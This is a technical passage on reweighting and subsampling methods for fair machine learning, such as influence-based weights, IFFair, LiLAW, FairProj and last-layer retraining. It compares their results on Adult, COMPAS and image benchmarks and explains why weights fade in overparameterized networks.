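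Lahoti and colleagues used race and sex only to evaluate the results. The fixed weights in the table need group labels because they are inversely proportional to group size.

| Dataset | Training | Overall AUC | AUC of worst-off group | AUC of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Adult | Fixed weights | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| Adult | Adversarial | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
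| Law school admissions | Ordinary | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| Law school admissions | Fixed weights | 0.794 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Law school admissions | Adversarial | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| COMPAS | Fixed weights | 0.744 | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

The large gain for the smallest group in Adult may come more from the adversary finding rare labels than from it finding the group. The adversary gave high weights to high-income people, who are only 23% of the data, even when the learner classified them correctly. Fixed weights inversely proportional to cell size, which also favour rare labels, raised the smallest group's AUC to 0.932.

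The method can miss a group whose members can't be identified from the features and labels. A linear model identified race from them with 90% accuracy in Adult and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS, where the worst-off group did not benefit. These percentages can overstate how well the features and labels reveal race, because in a dataset where most people are of one race, guessing that race for everyone already gives high accuracy.

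Wrong labels are another weakness, because the adversary gives more weight to regions with high error whether the mistakes are in the learner's predictions or in the records. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of Adult's training labels at random, the AUC for women fell. The earlier method performed about as well until 20% of the labels were wrong, then deteriorated much faster. Systematic errors are harder for a linear adversary to handle than random ones. If clinicians systematically miss illness in one group, the wrong labels form the kind of region the adversary is designed to upweight, and training will push a learner that correctly predicts illness there to reproduce the errors in the records.

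## Searching for weights example by example

Kamiran-Calders weighting gives everyone in a cell the same weight. Among the ten job applicants, all four hired men got a weight of 0.75, although a simple model estimated one man's chance of being hired at 69% and two others' at 98%. Li and Liu (2022) argue in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* that this is too coarse when some labels are unfair. A cell can contain both people who deserved their label and people who didn't, and a cell weight raises or lowers the influence of both. Li and Liu would rather reduce the influence of the unfair labels and leave the rest unchanged.

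Weights learned for each example can differ widely within a cell. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), the middle half of the weights for land birds photographed against water ranged from 0.34 to 7.79. Uniform weighting would give every image a weight of 1.

### Estimating the influence of one example

The obvious way to find out how an example affects a gap is to remove it, retrain the model and measure the gap again. With 50,000 examples, that means training 50,000 models. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. If f is the quantity of interest, such as a gap between groups, removing example i changes it by approximately

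∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ∇ℓᵢ(θ) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The product H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ) estimates how far the parameters would move if the example were removed. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts that movement into a change in the gap.

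Influence estimates are good for small changes to the training data but can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, the predicted share of applicants who get a job, and its loss is half the squared error. For the ten applicants, six of them hired, the best value is 0.6. A hired applicant has a gradient of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and H is 10, so removing that person should change the prediction by −0.04, to 0.56. Retraining gives 5/9, or about 0.556. But if a developer removes five hired applicants, the estimate is 0.40 and the correct answer is 0.20.

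Li and Liu estimate each training example's influence on both the fairness gap and the overall loss, measuring both on a separate validation set. They then use a linear program to find the smallest total reduction in weight that closes the gap without increasing the loss. Suppose the gap is 2 points. Removing example A would narrow it by 2 points but raise the loss by 0.001, while removing example B would narrow it by 1 point and lower the loss by 0.001. The solution is to cut both weights by two-thirds, which closes the gap and leaves the loss unchanged.

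Li and Liu prove that if the gap can still shrink, some reduction in weights will narrow it without raising the validation loss. The proof assumes a convex loss and sufficiently varied training data, and it holds only as far as the influence estimates are accurate. To compensate for errors in those estimates, they loosen or tighten the two constraints and choose the settings that work best on the validation set.

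In Li and Liu's experiments, achieving equal opportunity usually did not reduce accuracy. Demographic parity is harder to achieve without losing accuracy when base rates differ between groups. In a later test by other researchers, the demographic parity version lowered a logistic regression's accuracy on Adult from 82.6% to 80.7%.

These methods need group labels for the examples they use to measure the gap, but not necessarily for the training data. *FairIF* (2022) computes training weights when only a validation set has group labels.

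### IFFair

That later test comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, who propose a related method. It compares each example's influence on the two groups' losses:

1. Train an ordinary model.
2. For each training example, estimate how much its removal would change the total loss of the disadvantaged group, I₀, and of the advantaged group, I₁.
3. Flag the examples that appear to favour the advantaged group.
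4. Reduce their weights, subject to a limit on the damage to accuracy.
5. Retrain the model with the new weights.

IFFair-Uniform, one of the method's two variants, flags an example only if removing it would lower the disadvantaged group's loss and raise the other group's. It gives all flagged examples the same weight between 0 and 1, choosing the value that minimises a combined score for several fairness gaps. The developer sets the largest acceptable relative drop in performance, τ. If the original accuracy is 80% and τ is 0.02, accuracy must stay at or above 78.4%.

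IFFair-Diverse flags every example for which I₀ − I₁ is negative and gives each its own weight. Like Li and Liu's method, it uses a linear program that changes the weights as little as possible. One setting fixes how much of the available fairness improvement the weights must achieve, and another does the same for overall performance.

Because I₀ and I₁ are totals, the method can overlook useful changes when the groups differ in size. Suppose removing an example would lower the loss by 0.002 for each of 100 people in the disadvantaged group and by 0.001 for each of 1,000 people in the other group. The disadvantaged group benefits twice as much per person, but I₀ − I₁ is −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8, so neither variant flags the example.

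Yang and colleagues tested IFFair on seven datasets. With logistic regression, IFFair-Diverse reduced the demographic parity gap by an average of 54% and the gap in false positive rates by 82%. But the ordinary logistic regression was a weak baseline. It was 71.0% accurate at predicting who passes the bar exam, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary neural network.

The results for neural networks are therefore more informative. The table compares IFFair-Diverse with fixed weights inversely proportional to cell size. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending, used here to predict who needs a lot of care. The error gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

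| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 84.2% | 19.3 points | 20.2 points |
| Adult | Fixed weights | 80.3% | 20.2 points | 10.9 points |
| Adult | IFFair-Diverse | 84.1% | 17.3 points | 14.2 points |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 62.0% | 16.0 points | 28.2 points |
| COMPAS | Fixed weights | 59.2% | 3.7 points | 7.6 points |
| COMPAS | IFFair-Diverse | 61.7% | 8.4 points | 11.8 points |
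| MEPS | Ordinary | 85.2% | 11.6 points | 20.3 points |
| MEPS | Fixed weights | 78.5% | 8.7 points | 9.8 points |
| MEPS | IFFair-Diverse | 85.2% | 7.1 points | 6.7 points |

IFFair-Diverse kept almost all of the accuracy on these three datasets. Fixed weights lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points but narrowed the error gap further on Adult and COMPAS. A developer who cares more about accuracy than about a small error gap would choose IFFair here. Yang and colleagues also compared IFFair with label bias correction and adversarially reweighted learning, but not with FairBatch.

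The calculation with H requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Yang and colleagues therefore approximated each example's influence by computing it for the last layer only, which misses any effect the example has on earlier layers.

### Weights based on loss or distance from the decision boundary

A cheaper guide to an example's importance is how close the model is to getting it wrong. Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, reason that examples far on the correct side of the decision boundary, where the prediction changes from negative to positive, need little attention. Their method gives every cell the same total weight c and divides it according to each example's loss:

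wᵢ = max( (ℓᵢ − λ) / 2α , 0 )

The program chooses λ so that the weights in the cell add up to c. Examples with a loss below λ get no weight. The developer chooses α, which controls how evenly the method spreads the weight. After each update, the program retrains the model and recomputes the losses, until the weights converge.

Loss is highest for examples far on the wrong side of the boundary, so it doesn't measure closeness to the boundary. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses distance from the boundary instead. Within a cell, its weights are proportional to e^(−ηd), where d is the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. The table shows both methods for a cell of four people with a total weight of 4.

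| Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Loss-based weight, α = 0.25 | Loss-based weight, α = 1 | Distance-based weight, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.39 | 2.38 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
| 45% | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| 67% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The main disagreement is about the person in the top row. A high weight helps if this is an unusual but correct case that the model has failed to learn, but if the record is wrong, it teaches the model the mistake, which Li and Liu want to avoid. But when Chai and Wang added wrong labels to their data, their method's accuracy and fairness held up better than those of the methods they compared it with.

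On clean data, they compared their method with logistic regressions that used no weights or gave everyone in a group the same balancing weight:

| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 84.1% | 18.4 points | 14.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Adult | Equal within groups | 78.4% | 23.2 points | 1.6 points | 13.8 points |
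| Adult | Loss-based | 82.4% | 17.1 points | 1.7 points | 7.2 points |
| COMPAS | None | 65.2% | 22.3 points | 21.1 points | 17.4 points |
| COMPAS | Equal within groups | 62.2% | 9.1 points | 6.5 points | 19.1 points |
| COMPAS | Loss-based | 63.4% | 1.8 points | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

Loss-based weights did better on both datasets, except for a negligible difference in true positive rates on Adult. They hardly changed the demographic parity gap on Adult, where base rates differ a lot. The method doesn't aim at demographic parity, and Chai and Wang consider that measure inadequate on its own.

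Hu and colleagues were mainly concerned that a model can be fair on its training data and unfair on new data. In their experiments, this happened with both FairBatch and label bias correction. They suggest that equal weights within a cell leave many people close to the model's decision boundary, where a small change in the data reverses their predictions.

Their own method reduced the equal opportunity gap on Adult test data from 9.13 points to 0.08, with accuracy almost unchanged at 84.3%. Sampling error makes a gap that small hard to trust. If a fifth of Adult is set aside for testing, the test set contains about 360 women with a high income, and correctly classifying one more of them changes their true positive rate by 0.28 points. Even a model with no gap in the population would typically show a gap of about 2 points in a sample this size.

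### Boosting with balanced training weights

Boosting already gives each example its own weight, and AdaFair adjusts these weights according to the measured gap in error rates. FairProj, the method in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, instead balances the weights directly. In each round, it finds the weights closest to the ordinary boosting weights that give the two groups' positive examples nearly the same total. The next simple classifier trains on these balanced weights, but the size of its vote depends on its accuracy under the ordinary ones.

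Suppose men's positive examples have 40% of the boosting weight, women's have 10% and negative examples have 50%, and the developer allows the men's and women's shares to differ by at most 10 points. The closest acceptable weights give 27.5% to men's positives, 17.5% to women's and 55% to negatives. The weights of all positive examples from the same group change by the same factor, so women's positives that earlier classifiers misclassified still have more weight than those they classified correctly.

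The paper proves that balancing can reduce a classifier's advantage over a coin toss by at most

δ = √(KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the balanced weights are from the ordinary ones. In the example above, δ is about 0.15, or 15 percentage points of accuracy. The training error is then certain to shrink as long as each classifier's advantage is larger than δ. In the paper's own test on Adult, the average advantage was 0.133 and δ was 0.326, so the guarantee did not apply. The bound was also very pessimistic, because the advantage actually fell by only 0.002.

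| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary boosting | 85.4% | 18.5 points | 100 |
| Adult | Kamiran-Calders weights | 85.3% | 11.5 points | 100 |
| Adult | FairProj, 25 points allowed | 81.1% | 4.3 points | 10 |
| Adult | FairProj, 10 points allowed | 80.4% | 2.9 points | 5 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary boosting | 66.9% | 18.8 points | 100 |
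| COMPAS | Kamiran-Calders weights | 66.2% | 17.9 points | 100 |
| COMPAS | FairProj, 25 points allowed | 66.9% | 18.8 points | 100 |
| COMPAS | FairProj, 10 points allowed | 66.0% | 16.9 points | 17 |

On COMPAS, the weights were already within 25 points of balance, so the looser limit changed nothing. The predictions still had a gap of 18.8 points. As the paper warns, balanced weights do not guarantee balanced predictions. The simple classifiers minimise weighted errors without trying to equalise error rates, and their votes come from the unbalanced weights.

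On Adult, the gap narrowed a good deal, but boosting stopped after 10 rounds or fewer because the new classifiers were no longer better than chance under the ordinary weights. Some of the change may therefore come from stopping early. Comparing FairProj with ordinary boosting stopped at the same point would help show how much.

### Learning from difficulty without the sensitive attribute

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, weight examples by difficulty alone. Their method uses two numbers for each example: the probability s that the model gives to the recorded label, and the highest probability m that it gives to any label. An example is easy if the model confidently agrees with the label, hard if it confidently disagrees, and moderate if it is unsure. The weight is the sum of three terms, one for each kind of example:

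w = σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + e^(−(δs − m)²/2)

where σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 3, δ = 2 and β = 1, an easy example (s = m = 0.9) has a weight of 2.03, a moderate one (s = 0.45, m = 0.55) has 2.16, and a hard one (s = 0.1, m = 0.9) has 1.83. After each training batch, the program adjusts α, β and δ to reduce the weighted loss on a validation batch. The method thus learns only three numbers, however large the dataset.

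The effect on fairness was small. For a neural network trained on Adult, the demographic parity gap between the sexes fell from 17.1 points to 16.3, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 5.2 to 2.5. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Among the 94 American Indian people in the results, the true positive rate went from 2.9 points above that of white people to 11.4 points below, though a few predictions could account for the change in a group this small.

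Moturu and colleagues explain that the method can help a disadvantaged group when its members are harder to classify. This is only partly true of women in the Adult dataset. The model was 11 points more accurate for women than for men, because so few of the women have a high income. Some high-income women are hard to classify, but so are many men.

The method is mainly meant to handle wrong labels. The proof that its weights can separate right labels from wrong ones requires that a true case be more likely to get the correct label than any particular wrong one. Diagnoses of postpartum depression may not meet this condition. In the Michigan study by Hall and colleagues, fewer than half of the Black women who reported symptoms had a diagnosis, and the same was true of the white women.

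### Evolving better weights for each cell

A developer can also keep one weight per cell but search for better values than a formula gives. Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2 and trains a random forest with each. It gives priority to sets that no other set beats on both predictive performance and fairness. To make a new set, it usually mixes the weights of two successful ones, and it occasionally changes a weight at random. Over 50 generations, it tries 1,000 sets.

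The comparison with Kamiran-Calders weights and equal weights covered 11 datasets and four pairs of goals. For each pair, the table shows the number of datasets on which the evolved weights gave a significantly better range of trade-offs than both alternatives.

| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets on which evolved weights beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
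| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
| AUC | Similar false negative rates | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | Similar false negative rates | 2 of 11 |

The two successes in the last row were the Los Angeles hospital's two sets of postpartum depression screenings.

Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can achieve it by giving people worse outcomes. In their example, group A has two people and group B has four. The original model accepts nobody from A and three people from B, a gap of 75 percentage points. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from A but accepts only one person from B, which reduces the gap to 25 points. Accuracy is 67% in both cases.

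The example is a good warning, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two fairness measures, because the gap in false negative rates also shrinks in it, from 100 points to 50, for the same bad reason. Noise may also explain the difference. False negative rates depend only on positive cases, so the search has less data for distinguishing good weights from those that do well by chance.

The scoring may also favour evolved weights, because a method scores higher when its models cover a wide range of trade-offs between performance and fairness. For the other two methods, the 1,000 forests differed only in their random seeds, while the genetic algorithm also varied the weights, which produces more variety. Saini and colleagues also picked the best trade-offs using test data, which a developer choosing a single model could not do.

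### Computing time, overfitting and explaining the weights

The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. Chai and Wang's weight update only requires sorting the losses, although the model must then train again. LiLAW adds one pass over a validation batch for every training batch. Influence methods train the model twice and compute second derivatives in between, and they need further training runs if the developer tunes their settings. The genetic algorithm needs by far the most computation, because it scores each set of weights by tenfold cross-validation and then retrains on the full training set. Trying 1,000 sets takes 11,000 training runs, or about 30 hours if each run takes ten seconds.

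Setting separate weights for thousands of examples risks overfitting more than setting four cell weights does. Suppose the validation set contains 50 positive cases from a small group, and the model finds 60% of them. The standard error of that rate is about 7 points. If a program adjusts the weights until the gap on these cases disappears, it partly fits the weights to chance, and new people may still face a gap of several points. Li and Liu keep the total change in weights small partly for this reason. IFFair estimates influence on the training data itself, so it has no independent check. With either method, the developer needs test data that was not used to choose the weights.

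Weights for individual examples are also harder to justify. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that reweighting makes the process less transparent because it subtly changes the composition of the data. Kamiran-Calders weights are at least simple to explain, since a hired woman counts 1.5 times because hired women are underrepresented in the data. An influence method can give two hired women with similar records weights of 1 and 0.2 solely because of how it estimates their records affect predictions for other people. A low weight is not evidence that a label is wrong, and it may change when the developer draws a different validation set.

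To test whether separate weights for each example are worth having, the developer can replace each example's weight with the average for its cell and retrain the model. If accuracy and the gaps between groups stay about the same on new data, the cell averages are the better choice because they are easier to explain and check.

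## Making weights take effect in neural networks

Changing the weights on training examples may have little effect on a neural network's predictions if the network is overparameterized, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. A small model has to make errors on some people, and the weights influence which people those are. An overparameterized model can fit everyone without this trade-off, so each weight ends up multiplying a loss that is already close to zero.

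### Why weights fade

Even tiny losses produce gradients, and a larger weight still gives an example a larger share of them. But that share matters less and less. An example's margin m is the model's score for the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. When m is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and the weighted loss is

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 9 therefore works like reducing the margin by 2.2. Once the model fits every example, further training lowers the loss mainly by scaling up the parameters, which increases all the margins. The weight then has less effect, because a reduction of 2.2 is large relative to a margin of 3 but negligible relative to a margin of 100.

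Suppose a model has a single input. All negative examples have the value 0, and the positives, which make up 10% of the data, have the value 4. The model's score is a(x − t), where t is the decision boundary and a is the steepness, which grows during training. Without weights, the best boundary for a given large a is about 2 + 1.1/a, which is too close to the positives. With a weight of 9 on each positive, it is 2. Weighting therefore moves the best boundary by about 0.22 when a is 5, but by only about 0.02 when a is 50.

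If a linear model can separate its training data, long training leads to the max-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain why the effect of weights fades in deep networks. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves for one class of nonlinear networks that positive weights can change the path of training but not the max-margin problem that the final network solves.

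Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the fading when they trained networks to tell cats from dogs. The weights ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. They had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 epochs they showed no clear relation to the share of images that a network classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure comes from majority votes among nine runs, which makes agreement more likely.)

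The effect of weights can take many epochs to fade, so weights may still work in a network that is trained only briefly. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but in Byrd and Lipton's tests its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. A developer can check whether the weights have an effect by training the model again with every weight set to 1. If the two models' predictions differ no more often than those of two models trained with different random seeds, the weights have no effect. A training accuracy of 100% in every cell is an early sign that this may happen.

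### How a large model sacrifices the smaller group

Fading can do harm only if the max-margin boundary serves at least one group poorly. The following example, simplified from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), shows why it may.

A lender has data on 100 borrowers, 95 from a majority group and 5 from a minority. One column is a shortcut that is right for everyone in the majority and wrong for everyone in the minority. Another column, payment history, is right for 80% of each group. A small model has only these two columns. A large model also has a separate column for each borrower, which lets it memorise that person's outcome without changing its predictions for anyone else. Reweighting gives both groups the same total weight, and subsampling removes all but five of the majority borrowers.

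| Model | Training | Accuracy on new majority borrowers | Accuracy on new minority borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No weights | 100% | 0% |
| Small | Reweighting | 80% | 80% |
| Large | No weights | 100% | 0% |
| Large | Reweighting | 100% | 0% |
| Large | Subsampling | 80% | 80% |

The large model has to memorise only the 5 minority borrowers if it relies on the shortcut, but 20 people with misleading histories if it relies on payment history. Long training favours the solution with the smallest coefficients, and each memorised person requires an extra coefficient, so the model mostly uses the shortcut. After subsampling, the shortcut still requires memorising 5 people, but payment history requires memorising only 2, so the model switches to payment history.

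Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. On the CelebA hair-colour task, they trained networks of increasing width with weights inversely proportional to group size. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, mainly because they misclassified blond men. Average error fell as width increased, so a developer who chose by average error alone would have picked one of the networks that did worst on this group.

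Subsampling reversed the trend. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's average of 11.3%. In simulations, larger models did worse on the smallest groups only when those groups were rare and the shortcut was at least as informative as the real signal.

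### Simple balancing compared with specialised methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested whether complicated methods were necessary. They used CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a religion. They implemented reweighting through weighted sampling.

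The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last two columns show how many points of worst-group accuracy each method lost when the procedure changed. One column covers training without early stopping and with little weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and the other covers choosing the final model by its average accuracy on the validation set, which doesn't require group labels.

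| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Loss with weak regularization | Loss when choosing by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 9.4 points | 15.6 points |
| Reweighting by label | 76.2% | 6.5 points | 13.1 points |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4% | 12.0 points | 17.2 points |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 1.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 10.3 points | 14.9 points |

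Group DRO, which adapts group weights during training, leads only because of MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and no other method exceeded 70%. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the shortcut (a word such as "never") appears in only a small share of the sentences.

Group labels mattered most for choosing the model. Reweighting with group labels instead of class labels alone raised worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points, while removing group labels from the validation set lowered it by at least 10 points for every method. If a developer can collect the sensitive attribute for only some people, it therefore makes sense to start with the validation set.

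### Early stopping

Reweighted models in these experiments often reached their highest worst-group accuracy early and then got worse. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain the early benefit using a small network trained on four handwritten digits. Two digits had 100 examples each and the other two had 10 each. Without reweighting, the network could distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

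They then analyse a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it appears in the labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between the first distinction learned and the last, relative to the time taken by the first, is

√R − 1

For R = 10, the delay is 2.16, so the last distinction takes about three times as long as the first. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency reduce the delay to 0.13, and it never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however large the imbalance. The final model is the same with or without weights. The analysis uses squared loss and covers only the training data, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop training.

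Early stopping also makes reweighting resemble subsampling, as Idrissi and colleagues point out. In one epoch on CelebA, balanced sampling draws each of the 1,387 blond men about 29 times on average but includes only about 43% of the 71,629 women without blond hair.

Developers should measure worst-group accuracy on validation data at least once per epoch and keep the checkpoint where it is highest. Training has gone on too long if accuracy for the smallest group keeps rising on the training data but falls on the validation data, even if average accuracy is still improving. If the smallest group has few validation cases, the apparent peak may be partly luck, so the final accuracy figure has to come from separate test data.

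Weight decay is an alternative because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. However, the strength of the decay then determines how much a weight of 9 counts, and no formula connects the two, so developers have to tune them together.

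### Subsampling and the data it discards

Subsampling keeps its effect during long training because it changes which examples the model has to fit. It was also faster in tests by Idrissi and colleagues, where an epoch took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for reweighting by group.

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest discards data, and the loss can be prohibitive when groups combine race and income. In the earlier illustration of 10,000 people in seven racial categories and five income bands, the smallest groups had about one positive case. Splitting each of the 35 groups by outcome gives 70 cells, and reducing them all to that size would leave 70 people. Without the two smallest racial categories, about 700 would remain.

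Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* that exact balance may not be necessary. In their theoretical model with four groups, balanced data gives an average accuracy across groups of 92.1%, and about a tenth of the 117,649 mixes on their grid reach at least 91.8%. Their method estimates how easily a model can recognise the label and the attribute, then calculates which change in group sizes should raise accuracy fastest.

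They tested this on 9,000 artificial images of birds. Repeating examples from small groups until all groups were equal left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% for the original data. Repeating them only up to the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%, and subsampling to such a mix reached 84.8%. (The paper's figures for subsampling to exact balance cannot all be right, because they put the worst group's accuracy above the average of all groups.)

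A developer can check whether subsampling has removed too much data by repeating it with several random subsets. If accuracy falls for every group, or a group's results change greatly from one subset to the next, the remaining data are too few. Balancing only the labels can also remove most of a rare group by chance. On CivilComments, subsampling by label lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 51.2%.

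### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network is a linear model whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. A developer can train the whole network normally, freeze the earlier layers, and retrain the last one on held-out data with balanced groups. This method requires group labels only for the held-out data. The last layer often has too few parameters to fit every held-out example, so weighting those examples can still affect what it learns.

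Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original and held-out data. Retraining generally helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original data. Earlier successes came mostly from hidden differences in balance, such as held-out sets that contained more of the minority groups.

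In the same experiments, giving more weight to the rarer label while training the whole network on CelebA led to very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer with balanced labels raised it to about the level of the best fully trained network.

The right weight depends on how much held-out data there is. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive it for two classes with squared loss, assuming that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both classes. If π is the share of the rarer class, r is the usual weight (1 − π)/π, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the best weight is

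w = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

When the rarer class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight for that class is 4 and the best weight is 7. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the theoretical worst-class error is 5.5% with a weight of 7 and 9.1% with subsampling. Weighting does better than subsampling here, unlike in large networks, because this last layer cannot fit every example.

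Because many features are redundant in practice, Stromberg and colleagues count only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features. A CelebA task where 21% of people had straight hair needed 3 directions. The formula barely changes the usual weight of 3.8 when there are 1,000 held-out images, but raises it to 5.3 when there are 20, and the larger weight produced a much lower worst-class error.

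No weight can equalise the errors once δ reaches 2π. When the rarer class makes up 5% of examples and there are 30 effective features, a developer needs more than 300 held-out examples. The developer can plot each group's validation error for a range of weights. If the curves never cross, even at very large weights, the developer needs more data or fewer features. If the worst group still does badly after retraining on ample balanced data, the earlier layers have probably not learned the features that group needs, and changing the last layer cannot add them.

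### Losses that adjust margins

A developer who wants to train a large network to the end on all the data can change the loss so that small groups get a larger margin. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three kinds of adjustment in one formula:

loss = ω log(1 + e^ι e^(−Δm))

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive adjustment, and Δ multiplies the margin m. All three can differ by label and group. For linear models that can separate the training data, ω and ι provably lose their effect as training continues, but Δ does not.

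In the example with one input, suppose Δ is 0.5 for the positives at 4 and 1 for the negatives at 0. A positive example then needs twice the margin of a negative one to reach the same loss. The boundary settles at 1.33, twice as far from the positives as from the negatives, and stays there even with more training.

The multiplier has the opposite effect at the start of training. When all scores are zero, the gradient is proportional to Δ, so a value of 0.5 makes the rarer examples count half as much. The additive adjustment can offset this. Developers should track the small group's accuracy from the first epochs, when a temporary drop may be due to the multiplier. If the drop persists, the additive adjustment is probably too weak. If the larger group's errors rise sharply late in training, the multipliers have moved the boundary too far.

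With several groups, the multipliers no longer translate directly into ratios of margins, so the developer has to tune them on validation data. Kini and colleagues also combined the adjusted loss with group DRO, which gave the best worst-group results in their experiments.

### From image benchmarks to tables of people

Fading is a smaller problem for many tabular datasets about people because the models can't fit all the training data. Two defendants with the same recorded history can have different outcomes, so a model given only that history must get one of them wrong. The IFFair tests on Adult showed that modest neural networks can remain sensitive to weights. Moturu and colleagues found that adaptive weights moved most disparities by race and age on Adult closer to zero in a three-layer network. Fading is more likely in a large network trained for many epochs on a small table with many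 columns, such as Communities and Crime, which has 113 columns for 1,994 communities.

The choice of model may matter more than the choice of weights. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model, in more than 340,000 configurations, on eight tabular datasets about people, including Adult and COMPAS. The study divided each dataset into four groups using two attributes, such as race and sex or race and income level. Ensembles of decision trees, trained without any fairness adjustment, matched or beat group DRO and several fairness methods on worst-group accuracy in all but two cases, and in those two the difference was not statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO. Groups with similar accuracy can still have different false negative rates, so a developer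 who starts with trees still has to measure those rates.

Balancing is riskier for data about people than image benchmarks suggest. The background of a photograph provides no real information about the kind of bird in it, so a model can ignore it without losing useful information, but race or income may be associated with a true difference in risk. Giving every combination of group and label the same total weight also sets the positive share to 50% in every group. If the true share is 10%, the model gives a person at average risk a predicted probability of about 50%, which a clinician or lender would have to correct before using it as an estimate of risk.

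## Checking the result: accuracy, and which group bears the errors

After training a model with weights, a developer should compare its overall accuracy and each group's errors with those of a model trained without weights.

### How much accuracy equal rates cost

Kamiran and Calders start from an ideal model that predicts every recorded label correctly. Its demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates, so narrowing the gap requires some wrong predictions. They prove that the smallest possible loss of accuracy is

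(smaller group's share of the data) × (reduction in the gap)

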